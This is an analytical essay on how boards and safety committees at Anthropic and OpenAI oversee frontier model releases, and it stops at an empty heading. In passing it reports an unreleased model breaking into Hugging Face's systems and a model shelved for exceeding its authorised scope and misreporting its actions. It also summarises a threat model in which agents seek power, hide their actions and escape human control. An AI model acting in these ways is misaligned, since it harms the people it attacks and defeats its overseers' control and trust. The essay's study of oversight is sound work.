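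Anthropic's new policy replaced the earlier reports with a Risk Report that covers the company's deployed models together and is published every three to six months rather than with each new release. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the written procedure for notifying the board applies to Risk Reports. Directors could therefore learn about a model's test results well after its release, although managers are free to tell them earlier.

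The rewrite also added a requirement that both the board and the LTBT approve the Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. In the biological example, managers might argue that a rival's model already gives novices the same help, so releasing their own with the faulty filter would hardly change the chance of an attack.

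Anthropic is right to treat this argument with special care, because every developer could make it at once. If five companies each released a dangerous model on the grounds that the other four had, nobody would have judged the total risk acceptable.

The approval rule has a gap, however. Under the policy's current text, the board has to approve the report only if the argument about marginal risk plays "a major role". If managers rely on the argument to a lesser extent, they must explain it in the report but do not need the board's approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two executives seeking approval may effectively decide whether they need it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, describes a lower threshold, with approval required when a decision is "partly based" on marginal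 risk.

Later versions mostly strengthened the LTBT. Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) says that since April the LTBT can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and they have 30 days to comment. The directors could therefore approve a report before they read the reviewers' criticism. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews first, and may later require this.

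OpenAI's changes have added more checks by managers and staff than decisions for directors. When the company revises its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", wording that does not require either body to approve them.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack in the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the level below, "High". For a model at Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company never intends to release the model.

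OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused some training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring and security. OpenAI also promised to revise its *Preparedness Framework*, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. The announcement described in detail what staff must do but did not mention the board.

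By November, a model needed to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This is a company blog post, which may be less precise than a policy, so the wording doesn't prove that OpenAI has weakened either body's role. But "may" leaves unclear which decisions the committee will see, and a director would want to know that before a model reached the second review.

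The three possible roles for a board now look like this at the two companies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the policy | The board approves changes, in consultation with the LTBT. | The SSC and the Irish board see material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* "for oversight". |
| Receiving reports | The board and the LTBT receive each Risk Report after managers approve it. | The SSC can require reports from management. |
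| Deciding on models | Managers decide, unless marginal risk plays a major role. | Managers decide, but the SSC can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. |

The other four developers' frameworks assigned their boards much less when Stelling and colleagues graded them in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which reviewed updates. Microsoft's gave senior executives authority over risks, and Meta's referred to a leadership team. xAI revised its framework in August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several commitments, including those about outside testing.

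### Legal duties and the White House accord

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law contains little about boards. *Corporate Governance 2026*, a law firm's guide, summarises the law's governance requirement as "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out its risk processes (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026). A developer could meet this requirement with a committee of managers. The only role the guide mentions for directors is to receive, along with officers, quarterly reports about whistleblowers' disclosures.

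This gives developers an incentive to promise less. A developer whose SB 53 framework says directors will approve every dangerous model could violate it by skipping one approval, whereas a promise that managers will follow a sound process is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues also note that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, although they regard this exposure as part of a framework's purpose.

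OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their boards' strongest powers in voluntary documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's SB 53, but it refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how the company decides on releases. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and covers SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. It is therefore unclear whether California could penalise either company for bypassing its board.

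The EU Code of Practice is more specific. It expects signatories to make a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how the company manages systemic risks (severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models). The duty is to oversee the process, so a signatory can meet it without asking directors to approve any model. For the EU, OpenAI has assigned this oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models there. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board may struggle to resist OpenAI's management in San Francisco.

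The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, from September 2026, goes furthest on board structure. Its signatories agree to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as follows:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work, and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
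- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The committee would hear directly from people who had tested the controls, much as Meta's privacy committee hears from its assessor. It would oversee controls and repairs but would not approve releases. The company could therefore release a model that was too dangerous even with its controls working as designed, and the committee could still have met all its duties.

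The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose evaluators and tests that suit it.

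California can therefore fine developers but requires little of their boards, and the accord's greater demands on boards carry no penalties. A law requiring the accord's committee would combine those demands with penalties, and the accord allows for the possibility that its measures will become law. But as with the Dodd–Frank mandate for bank risk committees, the requirement might produce committees without reducing risk.

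### Whether directors should approve individual models

Leaving most decisions to managers is reasonable, provided that directors can see those decisions. Some can't wait for a board meeting. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

Directors who approve a release also become partly responsible for it, and may be reluctant to admit it was a mistake. Internal auditors avoid making management decisions for a similar reason. Frequent approvals would also become routine. If a company released 20 models and updates a year, a board that met six times would have to approve three or four at each meeting, and most would not deserve much of its time.

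The main argument for requiring board approval is that it changes what happens when directors do nothing. If managers only have to inform the board, a release goes ahead unless directors take the uncomfortable step of opposing the chief executive, which boards rarely do. Requiring approval makes the release wait until managers have persuaded the board, and means they must present their evidence while directors can still act on it.

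Timing is especially important for harms that a company cannot undo. OpenAI or Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied. Even if a board can reverse a release and does so the next morning, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

The evidence does not settle the matter. Ittner and Keusch's results give some support to boards that concentrate on the risk management system, but their study was unlikely to detect the effect of a few decisions about catastrophic risks. Board approval could also be a formality. Managers usually gave the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied a single option, and a safety committee that received only a recommendation to release would probably accept it.

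It is probably best to require board approval for a few decisions and leave the rest to managers. Directors might have to approve a model before release if it crosses a new capability threshold, if its safeguards fall short of the written standard and managers still want to proceed, or if the Safety Advisory Group or its equivalent objects. If three of the 20 releases met one of these conditions, directors could review each one properly. Staff could pause a model at any time without asking anyone.

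Managers should not be able to decide for themselves whether a condition applies. It is easier to verify that a test failed or that someone formally objected than that an argument played "a major role". Even then, managers could choose an easy test or discourage objections, so the committee would need the right to require that any other decision be brought to it.

Boards should also approve some decisions made long before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a board that voted only on releases would not have had reason to consider it. For models that may be able to attack other computers or evade their developer's control, directors could approve the conditions under which staff train and test them, including any internet access. Directors would approve a written limit that staff could not relax without the board's agreement, but would not need to approve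 each experiment.

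## The power to stop a model: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release of a model that has passed every test in the company's safety framework. In the biological example, the safeguards met a written standard that counted attempts instead of people. The committee could have held that model back without showing that anyone had broken a rule. But this power is useful only if directors can withstand the reaction to its use. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, and he returned within a week.

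### What the committee can require

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have legal authority over charities. They let the final plan go ahead in return for commitments, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

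Both documents make the SSC a committee of the Foundation's board rather than the company's. It oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The California agreement also commits the Foundation and the company to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

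OpenAI's own documents give the committee a weaker role. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves the power to reverse managers' decisions to the full board. OpenAI last updated that framework in April 2025, before the attorneys general set their conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the framework does not reflect the committee's own power to stop a release.

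The committee's power over training is less clear. The conditions cover "model development", and a pause in training could count as a safety measure. But the strongest measure listed is halting a release, and stopping a large training run could cost the company more. The contract might settle the question, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published it or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". Power over training matters for the risks of cyberattack and loss of control because a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.

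The conditions also change the duties of OpenAI Group's directors. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, rather than balancing competing interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. A director could still argue against withholding a model because it would deprive patients of new medicines, but not because it would lose investors money.

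Public officials can enforce these commitments, whereas only large shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But the company does not have to report what the committee decides about each model, so the attorney general might not know if the committee stopped using its power.

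### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Only the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which it cannot lose without its own consent. If the directors ignored the SSC, the Foundation could in principle replace them all.

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards in September 2026, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sits on both. If the Foundation's directors used their power to replace the company's board, they would mostly be replacing themselves. If the committee blocked a model and managers objected, most of the directors deciding whether to support the committee would also be responsible for overseeing the company's sales and fundraising.

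To address this problem, the conditions bar the committee's chair from being a director of the company, but let the chair attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receive the same information as its directors. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation also had to have a second director who was not on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, though one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

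Unlike the order that governs Meta's privacy committee, the conditions don't protect the SSC's members from removal. The Foundation's board could presumably replace an SSC member it found inconvenient, and it is not clear that this would count as a change to the committee's "authority" that requires advance notice to California.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If halting a model reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper. That is ten times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend on charitable work over the following year. Its directors have a duty to put the mission first, but some might sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

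### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal authority to do this because the nonprofit controlled the company, and investors could not vote them out.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. According to California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any employees who left. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

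The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have been left with few researchers, while its former staff built similar models at a company it did not control. Even a director who was sure that Altman should go might have decided it was safer to take him back. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since many owned a stake in the company and were waiting to sell some of it.

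People who were there still disagree about why the board acted. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2026 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, took Altman and the company to trial, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission. In video depositions for that trial, former directors said they had raised concerns about safety processes, according to Courthouse News.

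Some of the testimony supported the directors' complaint about Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said her concern was that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Musk's lawyer also claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, a governance expert, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. But he was assuming that the lawyer's claims were true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so his testimony does not help establish what happened.

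Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In March 2024, a law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board reached a similar view, concluding that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm also found that the old board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

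KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict covered Musk's claims about the charity and did not address whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors can lack important information even if nobody intends to deceive them. Altman's intentions matter a great deal in judging him, but a board that learns of a major launch from social media can't oversee the launch's safety, whatever the reason it wasn't told. The dispute also shows why the directors found it so hard to win support. Their complaint about candour was general, much of it was based on private conversations, and they gave the public and the staff few examples at the time.

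A safety committee might be in a stronger position than the board was in 2023. Delaying one model by a month threatens employees and investors far less than removing a popular chief executive, and the committee could cite a failed test as its reason. But if it tried to stop OpenAI's main product for a year while competitors kept releasing theirs, it could face much the same resistance.

### From recommendations to a veto

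The board set up the first version of the committee in May 2024. It named Taylor as chair, with D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as the other members, and gave them 90 days to produce recommendations for the full board (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman would have been helping to judge decisions that he and his managers had made. Retired general Paul Nakasone joined the committee in June.

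OpenAI reconstituted the committee that September without Altman and Taylor. The Decoder listed Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The new committee and the board jointly reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that month. The attorneys general later built on this version of the committee.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
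| Chair | Taylor, who chaired the full board | Kolter | Kolter, who may not join the company's board |
| Altman's position | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Stated power | To make recommendations to the full board | To delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns | To require safety measures, including a halt to a release that meets OpenAI's thresholds |
| Outside check | None stated | None stated | California's attorney general must have notice of material changes to its authority |

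The California agreement describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already had, so the last column may overstate how much changed in 2025. The main gain was that OpenAI could no longer weaken the committee without the attorneys general finding out. Fortune (2025) reported that the conditions made Kolter's position more significant than it was when he took it.

### Kolter, Christiano and the committee's independence

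Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer website. Nakasone used to lead the National Security Agency, and Seligman was Sony's chief lawyer. The four are well suited to questioning managers about cyberattacks and legal duties. None of them built a career in biology, so they would probably depend on outside advice or OpenAI's own staff to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

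The committee also had no member known mainly for work on loss of control until Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He has evaluated frontier models for the US government.

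In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes the danger as severe and close. He thinks that AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research, and that each improvement could then speed up the next. Developers also train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. If both happened together, people could permanently lose control of systems much more capable than themselves.

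He estimates a 4% risk of such a catastrophe over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three, but stresses that these numbers are subjective. Taken literally, they imply a risk of about 11.5% over the second and third years combined if none occurs in the first, so he seems to expect the annual risk to rise. His estimate appears to cover the whole industry, not just OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no maximum probability to compare it with.

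Christiano does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he says that joining neither endorses nor criticizes the company's safety practices. Some people who share his estimates would refuse to join any developer, because a respected critic on the board may do more to reassure the public than to change the company. He answers, in part, that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is not yet evidence about OpenAI's safety, and the committee's private discussions are hard to count as evidence either.

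Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear the commercial argument for a release without taking on a director's duties to the company. The attorneys general secured this access only for the committee's chair, so OpenAI did more than it had to by giving it to Christiano.

Christiano's appointment also gave the Foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. That meets Delaware's condition. California's agreement says that a "current" Foundation director will serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano, although his appointment seems to serve the same purpose.

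The OpenAI Foundation's announcement ends with a note that Christiano will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". This appears to restrict his government work and leave him free to examine OpenAI's models as a director. The note calls him a "Senior Technical Advisor", which is his position at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models, and the rule would make little sense for a member of the SSC. The recusal protects the government's evaluations from his tie to OpenAI, but it doesn't address any loyalty he may feel to former colleagues at the company.

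Other directors have closer commercial ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. They are not known to sit on the SSC, but they help choose its members, and their votes could matter if the committee needed the Foundation's support.

Independent experts also need time and help, but the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This fits where the researchers work, but it is surprising from the chair of a board whose committee can overrule them. The California agreement requires the company to supply the staff and resources that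 the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### What the committee did in 2026

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. He said that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The two formal delays are some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the company. Seven months before the testimony, Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever done so.

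Kolter's account of these delays is limited evidence, however, because he was describing his own committee during a lawsuit against OpenAI. Outsiders do not know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A two-week delay for another test would reveal little about what would happen if the committee wanted to cancel a model that managers were determined to release.

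OpenAI's decisions since August 2026 have had much higher stakes. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's development and told the White House it would delay the release. Eleven days after its first announcement, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks.

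Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do (Fortune, 2026). His explanation is evidence of what managers thought, but not of whether directors had asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. In September, Not For Private Gain, which knew about both August announcements, was still asking OpenAI to disclose when the SSC had required safeguards or delayed models. OpenAI had said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had known of the earlier warning signs.

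On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, it could discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

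The release was a particularly good case for a specific-risk review because OpenAI had no finished standard to apply. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI will update it before any model reaches Critical, and it does not set out the safeguards such a model needs. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had promised the update but not made it when it gave Astra that designation. The SSC would have had very little to review if it had checked only whether staff followed the written procedure. Directors would have had to ask how testers had tried to get past the new protections, how often they had succeeded and what an attacker could do after one success.

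The committee had a duty to oversee managers' decision on Astra's safeguards, but that duty is not evidence that it approved the release or that its members saw the test results in time to change the outcome. OpenAI could have met the framework's wording with either a full review before the release or a briefing after it, but only the review would have given the committee a chance to stop the model.

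In late September, OpenAI temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions the halt but does not identify who ordered it. The same week, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of an earlier model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done.

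CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the SSC, which leaves open whether the committee made the decision, reviewed it or only heard about it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", but he objects to a private company making such choices alone, so the phrase doesn't show that managers acted without the committee.

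These decisions would be a weak test of the committee's power, even if it took part in all of them, unless it disagreed with management. Managers publicly supported the pauses and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and they wanted to release GPT-6 Astra. The SSC's power matters most when managers want to go ahead and the committee does not. The closest known examples are the two delays that Kolter described.

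Employees seem to think the committee is worth appealing to. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to it, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public has less information about the committee. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually, and Not For Private Gain calls for that report to explain how the committee has used its authority. For each model at the Critical level, the report could state whether the committee approved the release, reviewed it beforehand or learned of it later. OpenAI could do this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

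## Who appoints the directors: Anthropic's trust, founders and safety committee

Directors can challenge a chief executive more freely when he has no say over whether they keep their seats. Suppose a director thinks a model needs three more months of testing for biological risks, but the chief executive wants to release it now. If his allies vote on her re-election, she could lose her seat by opposing him. She might sincerely decide that she will do more good by giving in and staying on the board. If people with no stake in the company appoint her instead, she has less to lose by voting for the delay, and they might replace her if she always gives way to managers.

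OpenAI gave a committee the power to halt releases, but the Foundation's board chooses its members, and most of that board also oversees the business. Anthropic focused on who elects the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), created in 2023, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

### The share classes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock:

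| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but generally has no other vote | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders, which has one share | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |
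| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

Only Class A shares were for sale. They began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

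The founders have far more votes than their financial stake alone would give them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 13% of the company. But UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that the founders' share of voting rights does not depend on their financial stake, and that Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more shares.

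Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how it uses its share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four could include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens the structure to arrangements at other companies whose founders or owning families keep control. An important difference from Meta is that Anthropic's founders cannot elect or remove the board majority that the trust chooses, while Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who fills every seat on Meta's board.

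### Who fills the seven seats

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC has enough votes to elect the other three.

Three weeks before the filing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors as follows:

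- Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that common shareholders filled.
- Yasmin Razavi held the seat that investors with preferred shares filled.
- Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held three of the trust's seats.
- The trust's fourth seat was vacant.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors a majority, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. But another director resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by early October. Trust-appointed directors therefore held a majority for only a few weeks between April and early October, although the trust had the right to appoint a majority throughout.

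Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that Anthropic's proposed charter imposes additional approval requirements on one of the trust's four seats, so the trust may also need someone else's agreement to fill it. If that approval has to come from the nominating committee, which considers candidates for the board, the committee could leave the trust one director short of a majority by rejecting the trust's candidates.

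Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that handles director nominations. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried.

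Somewhat oddly, Anthropic's managers gain a say in nominations because a body that is supposed to be independent of them controls the board. This does little harm if the trust can fill all its seats alone. But if it needs the committee's consent to fill the fourth seat, a manager whom that director would oversee could help block the appointment.

### Counting the votes on a delay

Suppose testers find a way past a model's biological safeguards, and a director proposes delaying its release until staff have fixed the problem. The trust-elected directors support the delay and the others oppose it. The outcome depends on whether the trust has filled all its seats and whether its directors vote together:

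| Situation | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats have directors | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model |
| The trust's fourth seat is vacant | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, and the release goes ahead |
| All seven seats have directors, but one of the trust's four agrees with managers | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| The trust replaces that director with someone who favours the delay | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model |

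The charter in force before the offering let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, as loops explains. A tied motion to delay would normally fail even without this rule, for lack of a majority. The rule matters more when managers need the board's approval, since a tie would otherwise stop them.

Both the board and the trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk analysis. The trustees could therefore refuse approval even if the chief executive broke a tie on the board in his own favour.

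On most other decisions, the trust has to work through its directors. It cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Its four directors could vote to dismiss him, but the founders could keep electing him to the board.

Replacing a director would be harder than the last row of the table suggests. The trustees would have to learn how the director had voted, agree on removal, find a successor and give the successor time to read the evidence. Managers could release the model in the meantime. The threat of removal could influence the original vote, but only if directors think the trustees are following the company's safety decisions closely. The charter in force before the offering helped a little by requiring Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

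### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold trust seats, so the founders cannot vote them out for asking difficult questions. But a committee of two has no majority when its members disagree, and Narasimhan also runs a very large drug company, which limits his time for committee work.

Sharma says the committee "helps oversee" the safety and security of models, but he does not describe any power to stop a release. Before each release, a team of Anthropic staff tests whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Under the safety framework, managers normally make that decision.

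The committee is therefore probably advisory. Delaware law would let the board give it more power, including the power to block a model, but there is no sign that the board has done so. If Narasimhan and Liddell wanted to stop a release that managers supported, they would have to take the matter to the full board and win two more votes. Hastings could supply one, and the other would have to come from the trust's fourth director, or from Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

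OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has considerably stronger formal powers, since it can halt a release without asking the full board. But Anthropic's committee members are better protected from the people they oversee. Anthropic could combine the two advantages by letting its committee delay any model for, say, 30 days while the full board considers the evidence. Two directors could then prevent an irreversible mistake without being able to block a product indefinitely.

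### What the trustees and directors know

Anthropic intends the LTBT to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

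These three should be good at recognising a capable and independent director, which is easier than recognising a bad safety test. Stubbs also has the training to notice a badly designed experiment, and Bernanke has seen how regulated companies can misjudge extreme risks, but none of the three built a career in AI safety.

The outside directors' experience is more practical. Narasimhan's company has to show regulators that its drugs are safe, so he should be comfortable asking how large a trial was and what its designers left out, which are good questions for the biological example. Liddell knows how government works, and Hastings has run a large technology company. Unlike Christiano at OpenAI, none of the three is known mainly for studying how an AI system might escape its developer's control.

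Dario Amodei probably knows more about AI models than any of the outside directors. This helps when the board needs an explanation, but less when it needs to judge his own decisions. If an outside director doubts his account of a loss-of-control test, there may be nobody else on the board who can tell them whether the doubt is reasonable.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critic's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the LTBT a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is mostly fair. The filing describes the trust's purpose as helping to ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly, and the trust's main power is over who sits on the board. The safety framework also gives it a few narrow, direct safety tasks, such as approving certain Risk Reports and the choice of outside reviewers.

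A governance body could still greatly improve safety by choosing directors who understand it. The vacancy that opened in May was a good opportunity to appoint someone with technical knowledge of loss of control and no ties to management. Such an appointment would also be the easiest way to answer Mowshowitz's criticism, because it would require no change to the trust's powers.

### Whether founders and employees can override the trust

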